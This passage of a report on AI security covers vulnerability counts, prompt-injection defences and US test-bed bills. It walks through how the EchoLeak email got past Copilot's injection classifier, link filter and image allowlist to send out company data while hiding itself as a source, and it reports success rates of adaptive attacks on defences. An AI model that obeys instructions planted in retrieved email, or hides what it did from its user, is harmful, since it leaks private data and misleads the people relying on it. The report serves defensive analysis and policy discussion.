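Some of the 294 gateways may be honeypots, which would accept an example key on purpose. One company can also own many addresses, so the gateways may belong to fewer than 294 companies. The scan does not show what each gateway protects or whether a criminal had already broken in. The other 2,780 gateways may not be safe either, because a gateway that rejects the example key may have a different flaw. Scanners detect only systems that face the internet, so they would have missed every laptop that was open to attack through the developer's browser.

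### Counting the flaws

In September 2022, Musser and colleagues knew of only one CVE entry about a flaw in a machine learning model. It concerned Proofpoint's email filter. An attacker could study the filter's behaviour, build a copy of its model, and use the copy to find messages that would get through. Musser and colleagues had only one example of real attackers using a research method, the poisoning of the chatbot Tay, which was one of 15 cases in MITRE's collection.

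By Trend Micro's count, the catalogue already had 1,112 AI-related entries by the end of 2021. The two figures are consistent because Trend Micro counts flaws in all the software and hardware around a model, including graphics processors. The newer counts depend just as much on definitions. Cisco Talos, a security research group, searched the catalogue for the names of AI products and a few terms such as "prompt injection". EngineerIT's *The number of vulnerabilities within AI services surged tenfold* reports that the security company Kaspersky counted flaws in AI services, tools and plugins.

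| Who counted | What they counted | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend Micro | AI software and hardware | 1,583 in 2024 | 2,130 in 2025 |
| Cisco Talos | Entries with chosen AI names and terms | 168 in 2024 | 330 in 2025 |
| Kaspersky | AI services, tools and plugins | About 94 in the last quarter of 2025 | 935 in the second quarter of 2026 |

For 2026 as a whole, Trend Micro forecast between 2,800 and 3,600 entries by its own definition.

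Part of the rise reflects the growth of the whole catalogue. Trend Micro counted 178 AI-related entries in 2018, just under 1% of the total. If that share had stayed the same, there would have been about 460 in 2025, so the catalogue's growth explains only a seventh of the increase to 2,130. The rest comes from AI's growing share, which reached 4.4%. There is more AI software than there used to be, and more people are looking for flaws in it. More searching can raise the count a lot. AI-related entries jumped from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, mainly because Google had systematically checked its machine learning library, TensorFlow, which had probably not become more dangerous that year.

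In 2026, AI models began to find software flaws in large numbers. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reported in July that new entries of all kinds in the CVE list of known software flaws were running more than 46% above forecast, because of AI-assisted discovery and changes in reporting. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, counted about 1,550 serious flaws published by notable organisations in June. That was more than three times the highest monthly count before April, when Anthropic announced a model that could find and exploit flaws on its own.

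Kaspersky's tenfold rise is far steeper than the growth of the catalogue as a whole, so something more specific to AI software must be contributing. Critical flaws rose only about fivefold, to 119, so their share of Kaspersky's total fell from roughly a quarter to 13%. This could happen if people searched harder and found many lesser flaws, but a wave of new and hastily written tools could produce the same pattern. Although the counts do not allow an exact split, most of the rise since 2022 probably comes from more software and more searching. There is no clear sign that the typical product has become less secure.

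The CVE catalogue is a poor measure of danger. Hundreds of organisations can assign CVE numbers, and Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* stresses that they differ in their priorities and in how many reports they can handle. Ray's missing login, which may have left many thousands of servers open, accounts for a single entry. Lists of attacks have gaps too. Musser and colleagues thought that MITRE's list severely undercounted real attacks, because companies do not like to publicise them. The Ray campaigns would not have added to the group's count of one, because the attackers used nothing from machine learning research.

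### Ordinary flaws and flaws in what a model has learned

Ordinary security practice would have prevented most of the problems described here. Ray's users needed a firewall and a login, and LiteLLM's needed to replace an example key. Of the AI-related entries that Trend Micro studied, only 664, about a ninth, had a standard label for the type of mistake. The ten most common types among them, such as missing permission checks and web forms that let an attacker insert commands, are all familiar from other software. Kaspersky's data for 2026 also points to weak access control, faulty logins and injected commands.

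Some popular file formats for saved models can hold program code as well as the model's numbers, and the code runs when somebody opens the file. Downloading a model from a stranger can therefore be as risky as downloading a program. Developers can avoid this risk by using a format that stores only numbers, but the numbers themselves may contain a backdoor, which checking the file format will not reveal.

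The Proofpoint flaw is in the model itself, because the filter's ordinary decisions revealed information about what it had learned. A firewall does not help when an attacker needs only to send emails and see how the filter treats them. The company can slow down copying of the filter by revealing less about each decision, but the filter still has to let some messages through and stop others. Agents have a related weakness, because even an agent well protected by logins and updates has to read messages and web pages that strangers wrote, and it may follow instructions it finds there.

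## An email that could extract company data: Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that works inside Outlook, Teams and other Office programs. Employees ask it to summarise their recent email or to find what colleagues have written about a project. Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, files and chats, and gives the most relevant passages to a language model along with the question. Anyone who knows the employee's address can add text to that mailbox by sending an email.

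An attacker can use this for prompt injection by putting commands in an email, much as researchers wrote them on signs for drones and robot cars. Unlike a *jailbreak*, in which users try to talk a model out of its own rules, prompt injection makes the user the victim. In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed a prompt injection flaw in Copilot that it named EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). A single email from an outsider could have made Copilot send out private company data.

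### From the inbox to the attacker

Aim's own account, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), describes a chain of weaknesses, most of which defeated a Microsoft safeguard.

The email contained only text. Microsoft used a classifier to block prompt injections before they reached Copilot's model, but the researchers got past it by wording the email as a request to its human recipient and never mentioning AI.

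The email had no effect until the employee asked Copilot a question. It touched on many office topics, so Copilot's search was likely to pick it up. The model then had the outsider's text and the company's private documents in the same input. It followed the outsider's instructions, picked out the most sensitive information and wrote it into a web address in its answer. When a browser opens a web address, it sends the whole address to the site's server, so opening this one would deliver the information to the attacker.

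Microsoft had anticipated this too, and a filter removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers, but it missed a less common way of writing a link. A user would still have had to click the link, so the researchers made Copilot present the address as an image, which a browser loads automatically. The last safeguard was a list of sites from which the browser could load images. The attacker's site was not on the list, but the data left through one of Microsoft's own services, which was on the list and would fetch content from other sites on request.

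The email could also tell Copilot not to cite it as a source, so the employee would have had little reason to suspect anything.

Security researchers call such an attack "zero-click" because the victim does not have to open a message or follow a link. The employee still had to ask Copilot something that led it to retrieve the email. The attacker could get only what was in the model's input at that moment, such as the conversation so far and the documents Copilot had retrieved.

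Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, call this the first known case of prompt injection causing a concrete data leak from an AI system in commercial use. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) saw less novelty in it, describing it as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. EchoLeak's main advance over a similar Copilot flaw, which Microsoft had already fixed, was that the user didn't have to click a link. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), a researcher found in February 2024 that a phishing email could make Copilot fetch private data from the inbox and hide it in a link, which the user then had to click.

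### Microsoft's fix

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished the patch in May. Both companies published the details on 11 June. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers did not have to install anything. Reddy and Gujral say Copilot now removes embedded images and the less common kind of link from material that comes from outside the company. Microsoft also reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. Removing links and images blocks the route the data took out, but it does not stop the model from following instructions in an email.

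Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in real attacks, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Ravia wrote that Microsoft had confirmed no customers were affected. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while it was rated 7.5 in the US government's vulnerability database.

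### Why the model cannot tell data from instructions

Microsoft (2025) explains the underlying problem in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*. An application combines the user's request and the outside text into one input for the model. The model writes its reply by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word, and anything in the input can influence the prediction. Developers can mark where the outside text begins and ends, and they can train the model to ignore commands inside the marks. But the marks are also part of the input, and training makes the model less likely to obey those commands without guaranteeing that it won't.

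Older software had a similar problem, which programmers solved. Many websites keep their data in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. A careless program builds each command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, such as a surname. In an attack called *SQL injection*, a visitor types a piece of SQL instead of a surname, which can change the command and perhaps let the visitor read or alter the whole database. To prevent this, the program sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the surname separately. The command is already fixed, so the database treats whatever fills the blank as a value to look up, even if it looks like SQL.

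Language models have no equivalent of the blank, so there may never be a complete remedy, argues David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He prefers to think of a language model as a "confused deputy", a program that someone can trick into using powers they lack themselves. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". He adds that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites had come to depend on SQL and few had defences against these attacks. He fears the same will happen with prompt injection as companies add language models to most of their software.

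EchoLeak worked partly because the model followed instructions in an email. It also relied on gaps in the link filter and the list of permitted sites. These were ordinary software flaws, which Microsoft could fix.

### The same flaw in other products

*Trust No AI* reports that Amazon's business assistant, Amazon Q, could also leak data through links, and that Amazon responded by no longer displaying them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a closer parallel, a 2025 flaw in OpenAI's ChatGPT called ShadowLeak. ChatGPT's Deep Research agent could read a user's Gmail and browse the web. An email with hidden instructions could make the agent find private information in the inbox and send it to an attacker's site. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have seen no trace of it on its own network. OpenAI learned of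 the flaw in June 2025 and fixed it in early August. There was no evidence of victims.

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send data out. Copilot and Deep Research had all three. Removing any one of them would prevent this kind of leak, but an email assistant would be of little use if it couldn't read private email or messages from strangers.

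The underlying weakness was still common in 2026. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) reports attacks on seven agents, including some running on Anthropic's Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. The testers gave each agent 1,024 tasks and planted instructions in the material it read. At first the attacks succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. When the attacker could revise the text and try up to 64 times, they succeeded on 31% of tasks against Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five. Many of these attacks only changed the agent's answer. For attacks that aimed to change something in an application, the success rates were 8% for Sonnet 5 and 29% for GPT-5.5.

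### Training and filtering

One defence against prompt injection is to make the model, or a filter in front of it, better at recognising instructions that do not come from the user. Microsoft both marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's instructions, a method called Spotlighting, and screens that text with a classifier. It calls these defences *probabilistic* because they make a successful attack less likely but do not rule it out.

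How well these defences appear to work depends heavily on the attacker. Developers often test a defence on a fixed set of known attacks, but a real attacker who fails can reword the text and try again. Government testers who measure how easily agents can be hijacked face the same problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, using attacks adapted to each one. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

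Fixed attacks on Spotlighting, for example, succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive ones succeeded more than 95% of the time. The success rate against a model whose developers had trained it to resist injection rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of the four filters still failed 71% of the time. Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants. The participants collectively beat the defence every time on a selection of the scenarios, while an automated search beat it 69% of the time.

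These attackers had large computing budgets, and some could see a filter's confidence score, which an outsider normally cannot. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a weaker attacker that learned only whether its attacks had worked and had six rounds to improve them. Its success rate against PIGuard, the most resistant of the four filters, still rose from zero to 28% when the filter protected OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini. PIGuard also removed harmless text that the agent needed, and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 67% to 44%. The choice of model mattered more than the filter. With no defence, the adaptive attacks worked 52% of the time on GPT-4o-mini but only 1.8% of the time on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

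Leading models have since become much harder to attack. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report that attacks from a public contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. But they also built a stronger automated attacker that could reliably trick even models that had looked robust in that contest. Every model they tested became much easier to trick when a more capable model ran the attack. The openly available models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash had very little resistance to these attacks, although they score well on tests of ability.

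These results may overstate the danger to actual products. The attacker's goal was a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, and a model might have refused a plainly harmful one. The researchers also switched off the protections that Google places around its Gemini models. Even so, a model that looks nearly immune to known attacks can fail against a stronger new one.

### Limiting what the system may do

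The other answer is to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit the damage they can do. Microsoft now advises developers to treat prompt injection as inevitable. Where possible, it uses *deterministic* defences, which ordinary code enforces regardless of what the model outputs. For example, Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to approve and send it.

David C passes on the rule that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no access to the company's files, so the EchoLeak attack could not have extracted them. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool if the remaining risk is too high.

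*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of nine set-ups against an adaptive attacker trying to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held used ordinary code to check everything the model wrote, and it allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. However, a program can look for a known secret fairly easily, while recognising confidential business information in general is much harder, and Copilot's link filter was also a check in ordinary code.

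CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, restricts what the whole system can do. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan for carrying it out. A second model reads emails and web pages but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of information came from and blocks forbidden actions, such as sending a private file to an address found in a stranger's email. An injected instruction may still distort a summary, but it cannot add a step to the plan.

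The table shows how CaMeL performed in tests by Ma and colleagues, which covered banking, workplace chat and travel. The attack figures are for the more successful attack, fixed or adaptive.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 58.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
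| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 50.4% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 22.6% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

CaMeL stopped almost all the attacks, but task completion fell by between a third and three-fifths. An owner might accept that loss with GPT-4o-mini, which followed most of the injected instructions. The loss seems too large to accept with Claude Haiku 4.5, unless the owner expects much stronger attackers than the ones in this test.

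Some of the loss is hard to avoid. A user may ask an agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address, which the agent can only do by letting outside text decide its actions. Filters also do badly on such requests. With GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack got past PIGuard 54% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside text, compared with 17% when the user had specified everything.

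Lighter restrictions can interfere less with an agent's work. Progent, which limits the tools an agent may use for a given request, lowered task completion by about 4 to 11 percentage points in the same tests and kept attack success to 8% or less. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found that an adaptive attack on Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, but cautions that the attack may have been weak. On a second, more open-ended set of tasks, Progent was close to unusable, cutting GPT-4o-mini's completion rate from 47% to 7%. With a newer design called ROPE, the completion rate on that set was 43%, and attacks succeeded no more than 3% of the time. Some of the researchers behind AutoDojo also invented ROPE, so an independent test would be welcome.

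### Vassilev's proof

Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST and first author of its taxonomy of attacks, argues mathematically in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) that no set of safeguards can ever be complete. The argument extends Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which showed that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth. The final version of the paper came out in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, and NIST announced it on 9 June.

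Vassilev assumes that an organisation's policy makes some prompts unacceptable. He treats all the organisation's safeguards together as a *checker*, a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of that statement. The first version of the theorem, proved below, allows prompts of any length.

1. There are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, because adding harmless words to one of them produces another, longer one.
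2. Take the statement "every program that prints the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". There are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. So for any *n*, the statement is true of infinitely many unacceptable prompts.
3. Suppose the checker could verify this statement for at least one such prompt. Somebody could then write a program that goes through all unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts one, and then prints that prompt.
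4. This program would be short. The number *n* appears in it only once and takes up about log₂ *n* bits, which is 20 bits if *n* is a million. If the rest of the program took up 50,000 bits, a program of 50,020 bits would print a prompt that only programs longer than a million bits can print. That is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement, although it is true of infinitely many prompts.

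Taken literally, the theorem is about the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt. NIST and Vassilev draw a much broader conclusion from it, that some prompt will always get past any finite set of safeguards. The proof does not establish this. A filter can block a prompt without using any information about the shortest program that prints it, and the prompts in the proof are by definition ones that the policy blocks. A system that refuses every prompt is also a simple counterexample to the broader claim, because it has one safeguard and no prompt can get past it. Such a system is useless, so a proof of the broader claim would need to assume something about how useful the system has to be, and Vassilev's proof does not.

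Vassilev's second theorem covers real models, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. This makes the number of possible prompts finite, so a list of all the unacceptable ones is logically possible. But Vassilev points out that there are too many possible prompts to test them all with the resources on Earth.

Even if the broader claim is true, an attacker cannot use it to find a prompt that works, and a defender cannot use it to estimate how long the search would take. Some harmful outcomes may also still be impossible. For example, an assistant with no connection to the outside world cannot send data there, however an email is worded.

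Vassilev's practical advice is sound with or without the theorem, because the experiments with adaptive attackers support it. He wants red teams to search constantly for new attacks, developers to update their safeguards against each one, and organisations to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack require more resources than attackers have.

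## The proposals for a national test bed

Vassilev recommends searching constantly for new attacks, but this is expensive, and many companies that buy AI lack the staff and tools for it. For about a decade, people in and around the US government have proposed public test beds, where developers, buyers and officials could measure AI systems in the same way. Several bills in Congress would create such test beds or something similar, but none appears to have become law.

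### From research plans to a test bed for government

The idea of a national test bed first appeared in research policy. The 2016 AI research plan from NITRD, the US government's coordinating programme for computing research, described attackers who contaminate training data or slightly alter an object so that a system fails to identify it. Two of the plan's seven strategies were to develop shared data and environments for training and testing AI, and to measure AI through standards and benchmarks. The government kept both in 2019, as MeriTalk's *National AI R&D Plan Update Introduces New Focus on Public-Private Collabs* reported. NITRD's updated plan, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), treats access to test data and test beds as a public good, since progress would suffer if only the few organisations that already hold valuable data could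 test AI properly. That August, NIST (2019) listed test beds among the tools needed to support AI standards.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018, was more concerned with systems the government itself would depend on. In its 2021 final report, the commission asked NIST to provide and regularly update standards, performance measures and tools for judging how far to trust an AI model.

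Huang (2022), in *Creating an AI Testbed for Government*, proposed a test bed for the AI that federal agencies buy to serve the public, such as programs that help the Social Security Administration find people likely to qualify for benefits. Tina Huang worked at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, and two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Federation of American Scientists, jointly published her memo. Agencies had no uniform way of checking whether the AI they bought was secure or would keep working in new conditions. Huang cited a study in which AI devices for detecting collapsed lungs, approved by US regulators, were highly accurate at one clinical site but did worse at another, where the patients were different.

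Under Huang's plan, an agency would send the test bed a packet describing each model's purpose, designer and training data, and the people it affects. A team that included lawyers, economists and anthropologists as well as computer scientists would decide how to test that model. The team would then write a "report card" describing its methods and findings, the ways the model could malfunction, and advice on monitoring it in use. Huang chose NIST as the host because measurement is its job and it already ran test beds for other technologies. She suggested borrowing experts from the General Services Administration, which helps agencies adopt AI.

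The memo has no cost estimate, and it leaves open whether an agency could keep using a model with a bad report card. Its plan to test each model differently is also in tension with its criticism of the country's lack of a uniform method. An agency could learn a lot about two models from report cards based on different methods without learning which model is more secure.

In 2023, Musser and colleagues urged governments to do more than write standards, which are too general to show whether a particular model is secure. They suggested that governments choose a few high-risk situations and build audit tools for them, which vendors could use to look for weaknesses in their own models. They cited NIST's voluntary testing of face recognition software as an existing example. Many vendors could use the same tool, so this plan avoids much of the case-by-case work in Huang's plan, but it covers far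 fewer uses of AI.

### The TEST AI Act

Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico first proposed a law on AI test beds in 2023. A summary from his office, *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence (TEST AI) Act* (Office of Senator Luján, 2023), gives the job to NIST and the Department of Energy. NIST would contribute its experience in managing the risks of AI, and the Department of Energy its national laboratories, which the summary describes as the only part of government with the computers and data to build and test advanced AI. The sponsors had other reasons to favor the laboratories, since Luján and three of his co-sponsors lead the Senate's National Labs Caucus, which works to raise the laboratories' profile, and all four represent states that have one (Office of Senator Durbin, 2025). Still, the laboratories own some of the world's largest supercomputers and are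 used to handling secrets.

Luján introduced a new version, the *TEST AI Act of 2025*, in May 2025. It defines a test bed as a "facility or mechanism" equipped for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing" of a technology's functionality, performance and security. The word "mechanism" presumably allows the definition to include software platforms such as NIST's Dioptra as well as physical facilities.

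NIST and the Department of Energy would run a pilot programme to find out whether test beds are a good way to develop measurement standards for the AI that federal agencies use. They would run tests, use the results to improve the measurement methods, and have people from government, industry and universities review the results. Because the pilot would be research into how to test AI, it would not produce product recommendations for buyers.

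| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The Commerce and Energy departments agree how to share staff and facilities | 180 days after the bill becomes law |
| Commerce sets up a working group | 90 days after the agreement |
| The working group completes a strategy for measurement standards | 1 year after Commerce sets it up |
| NIST develops the test beds, following the strategy | 2 years after the bill becomes law |
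| NIST reports to Congress | 180 days after completing the first demonstration |

This timetable is tight. If everyone uses all the time allowed, the strategy will be ready after 180 + 90 + 365 = 635 days. NIST must have the test beds ready within 730 days, which leaves it about three months to build them.

The working group would have at most ten members, drawn from the two departments, NIST, companies and universities. Citizens of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran could not join. Its strategy would have to cover standards for reliability, performance, capability, interpretability (how well people can understand the system's decisions), security, privacy, bias in the data, and the limits within which a system is fit for use. Security includes the system's tendency to leak data, which was the problem with Copilot. The limits on use would matter for a sign-recognition system, for example,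 if testers had tried it only on sunny afternoons.

The bill authorises no money, although NIST would have to tell Congress in a report what funding and staff it needs to continue. Developers would not have to take part. The Commerce Department would have to publish the strategy but not the test results. PolicySoup's tracking page, *TEST AI Act of 2025*, still listed the bill as in committee in June 2026.

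### The rival bills

The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* comes closest to Luján's bill. Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, introduced it in February 2026, reviving a 2024 proposal, as Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) reported. NIST and the Department of Energy would set up a test bed programme within a year. The programme would prioritise security weaknesses and would have to use existing tools as far as possible. Vendors of large general-purpose models, and of agents and robots built on them, could volunteer for testing. Only the vendor and NIST would see material the vendor considered confidential. Others might get combined figures with the names removed, which would not help a buyer choose between two products. As of September, PolicyRisk's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*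 showed no progress since the bill's introduction.

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would make testing compulsory for any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold meant to cover only the most powerful models. The developer would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and, on request, hand over the model's code, its training data and the model itself. A developer that released a model without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day. Red teams as skilled as sophisticated real attackers would test each model under classified conditions, mainly for dangers such as loss of human control or use as a weapon. The developer would receive a formal report, and Congress would receive an analysis of the results with recommendations for regulation. The bill does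 not require models to pass the tests, so a developer could legally release one that had done badly. In June 2026, LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* listed no action on the bill since its introduction.

A House bill to put CAISI into law has advanced further. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 on 25 June 2026. A June 2026 draft of the *AI Security and Innovation Act* does not mention test beds, but it would give CAISI much of the work that a test bed would do. CAISI would evaluate defences against prompt injection, jailbreaks, tampering with models and attacks through saved model files. It would also sign voluntary agreements with developers to evaluate advanced systems. CAISI's director could publish evaluations, but could not publish information supplied by a developer without the developer's consent. No government body could use that information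 to regulate the developer.

The committee did not settle how much funding CAISI should get. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for 2026 and that the bill would allow $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. The committee's chairman said in his *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that CAISI should perhaps get more than the amendments proposed.

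Cantwell has since moved from voluntary testing towards mandatory requirements. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes the six-point framework she released in October 2026, which contains no legal text. NIST would set standards for the most advanced models, and government and private testers would test those models continuously. Independent auditors would check that developers met the standards, and developers would have to publicly disclose potential risks and what they were doing to reduce them. She has not settled the penalties, which could be civil or criminal.

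| Proposal | Who must take part | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|
| TEST AI Act | Nobody | Reviewers from government, industry and universities; Congress gets a report |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Nobody | The vendor and NIST; others may get combined figures |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations | The developer and the government; Congress gets an analysis |
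| AI Security and Innovation Act | Nobody | CAISI, which may publish its evaluations |
| Cantwell's framework | Developers of the most advanced models | Not settled, but developers must disclose risks publicly |

The two compulsory proposals apply only to the most advanced models. Neither would require tests of a car's sign recognition, and neither is designed to test the ordinary software around a model, where attackers have done most of their damage so far. The TEST AI Act covers any kind of AI that federal agencies use, but it relies on volunteers. None of the five proposals would clearly give buyers a published result for each product.

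### The argument for sharing tests

The case for a public test bed starts from developers' incentives. A company that spends heavily on security may gain little if customers cannot tell that its product is safer. It gains even less from inventing a good way to measure security, because its competitors can use the method too. Musser and colleagues therefore think that industry may underinvest in security and that public money can help.

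Even when developers publish results, buyers have trouble comparing products because each developer chooses its own attacks and conditions. The campaign group ARI makes a related point about the most advanced models in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), arguing that there is no transparency if only the leading developers can tell whether the standards still measure anything meaningful.

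When many buyers are considering the same products, they waste effort if each runs its own tests. If 20 buyers each test the same 5 models, they run 100 tests in total, while a test bed that shares its results needs to run only 5.

The real saving would be smaller, because a shared test has to be more thorough and buyers still have to check their own set-up. Suppose that a shared test costs four times as much as a private one, and that each buyer spends a quarter of the price of a private test on checking each model in its own system. The total is 5 × 4 + 100 × ¼ = 45 times the cost of a private test, which is still less than half the cost of 100 private tests. Developers also update their models often, so the test bed would need a permanent budget. With four versions of each model a year, the total rises to 180 with the test bed and 400 without it.

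However, many businesses that use AI have no security practices for it, so many buyers would never have run their share of the 100 tests. A test bed would give them information they would otherwise lack, which is probably worth more than the savings. All buyers would need access to the results for each product, which the Future of AI Innovation Act does not guarantee them.

Supporters also argue that the government knows things about attackers that companies do not. At a Senate hearing, Cantwell said that federal agencies must lead the testing of advanced models, with help from the national laboratories and from experts in cyber security, biodefence and nuclear security (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*). The argument is convincing for weapons and for attacks by foreign states, and an executive order of June 2026 took up classified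 testing without waiting for Congress. It is less convincing for everyday products, because university researchers and security companies found the weaknesses in road-sign recognition, Ray and Copilot without secret intelligence.

A test bed that repeats its tests can show whether products are getting safer. Musser and colleagues wanted policymakers to track how vulnerable AI products are to known attacks over time, which they cannot do by counting CVE entries. But a model that resists known attacks may still fail against new ones, so a test bed would need to keep some old attacks for comparison with earlier years and add new ones to measure the current danger.

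### Objections and replies

Developers will tune their products to any test they can predict. A test bed can make this harder with *sequestered data*, which the tester keeps secret, as NIST does in its face recognition tests. It can also have red teams invent new attacks for each round. Developers learn something about the hidden test from every score, so the tester has to limit attempts and replace the data from time to time. Some tuning is welcome, though, because a model tuned to resist a realistic attack does resist that attack, even if the developer's aim was a better score.

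A good result may also give buyers false confidence. A test of the language model in Copilot could not have revealed the gap in Microsoft's link filter, because the filter was part of the software around the model. The usual reply is that a test bed should report success rates and test conditions instead of a pass. Huang's report card would list a model's limitations, and the TEST AI Act calls for standards on where a system is fit for use. This only partly answers the objection, because busy buyers want a yes or a no and vendors will quote their best number in advertisements. Testing whole products would help more, but it costs more and has to be repeated whenever any part of the product changes.

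AI's uses differ so much that some critics may doubt one facility can test it. Huang largely accepts this, so she wants a separate plan for each model. Musser and colleagues propose testing a few high-risk situations with reusable tools, which seems more practical. Many AI office assistants read email, for instance, and a test bed could attack all of them with the same set of malicious messages. It could not measure how much harm a leak would do to a particular company, so the company would still have to assess that itself.

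A test bed would collect details of weaknesses in many important systems, which would make it an attractive target for spies and criminals. Some flaws in models cannot be fully fixed, so the records could stay dangerous for years. Hawley and Blumenthal's programme would be an even more attractive target, because it could hold copies of the most powerful models. The Young–Cantwell bill limits who may see confidential material and allows for classified test beds. A tester could also delete the details of an attack after the developer has dealt with it. These precautions make it harder for outsiders to check the results. Publishing the attacks' success rates but keeping the working attacks secret would be a reasonable compromise, although criminals could still use the rates to choose which product to attack first.

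Private testers could do much of the work, and some lawmakers would prefer that. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, has said he would like a role for "independent judges". *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill from July, also relies on independent evaluation. Private firms can hire faster and pay better than a government agency, but a firm that depends on developers for its income has a reason to test them leniently. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, notes that the bill would require Congress's audit office to report every year on whether the auditors are still independent of the industry.

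Private testers would also need common methods to produce comparable results. NIST could develop these methods and leave most testing to private firms, and the Young–Cantwell bill is partly meant to encourage a market for private testing. An aide to Cantwell's committee suggested to Roll Call that government experts would test whether a model can help design biological or nuclear weapons, while outside firms might be better placed to test whether agents deceive their operators or escape from a test environment.

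## Testing on secret data: NIST's face recognition tests and its 2026 AI programme

NIST has run public tests of face recognition software since around 2000. Developers volunteer their software, NIST runs it on photographs the developers have never seen, and anyone can look up each developer's error rates. This is much of what supporters of a national AI test bed want, but it covers only one narrow task. In July 2026 NIST launched a broader programme on the same principle.

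### How a test on secret data works

The tester keeps sequestered data to itself, so developers must send in their software. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* sets out the steps for one of the face tests. A developer signs an agreement, adapts its software to an interface that NIST has published, checks it with a program that NIST supplies, and sends NIST an encrypted copy. Entry is free and open to developers from any country.

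The tests also protect developers' secrets. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* explains that developers submit their software in compiled form, so NIST can run it without learning how it works.

NIST has far more photographs than most developers could collect, including police mugshots and pictures from visa applications and border crossings. For a 2018 report, NIST used more than 30.2 million photographs of 14.4 million people. Publishing them would have invaded those people's privacy and spoiled the test.

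NIST accepts only one entry per developer every four months in most of its face recognition tests, to limit what developers can learn about the hidden photographs from their scores.

### False matches and false non-matches

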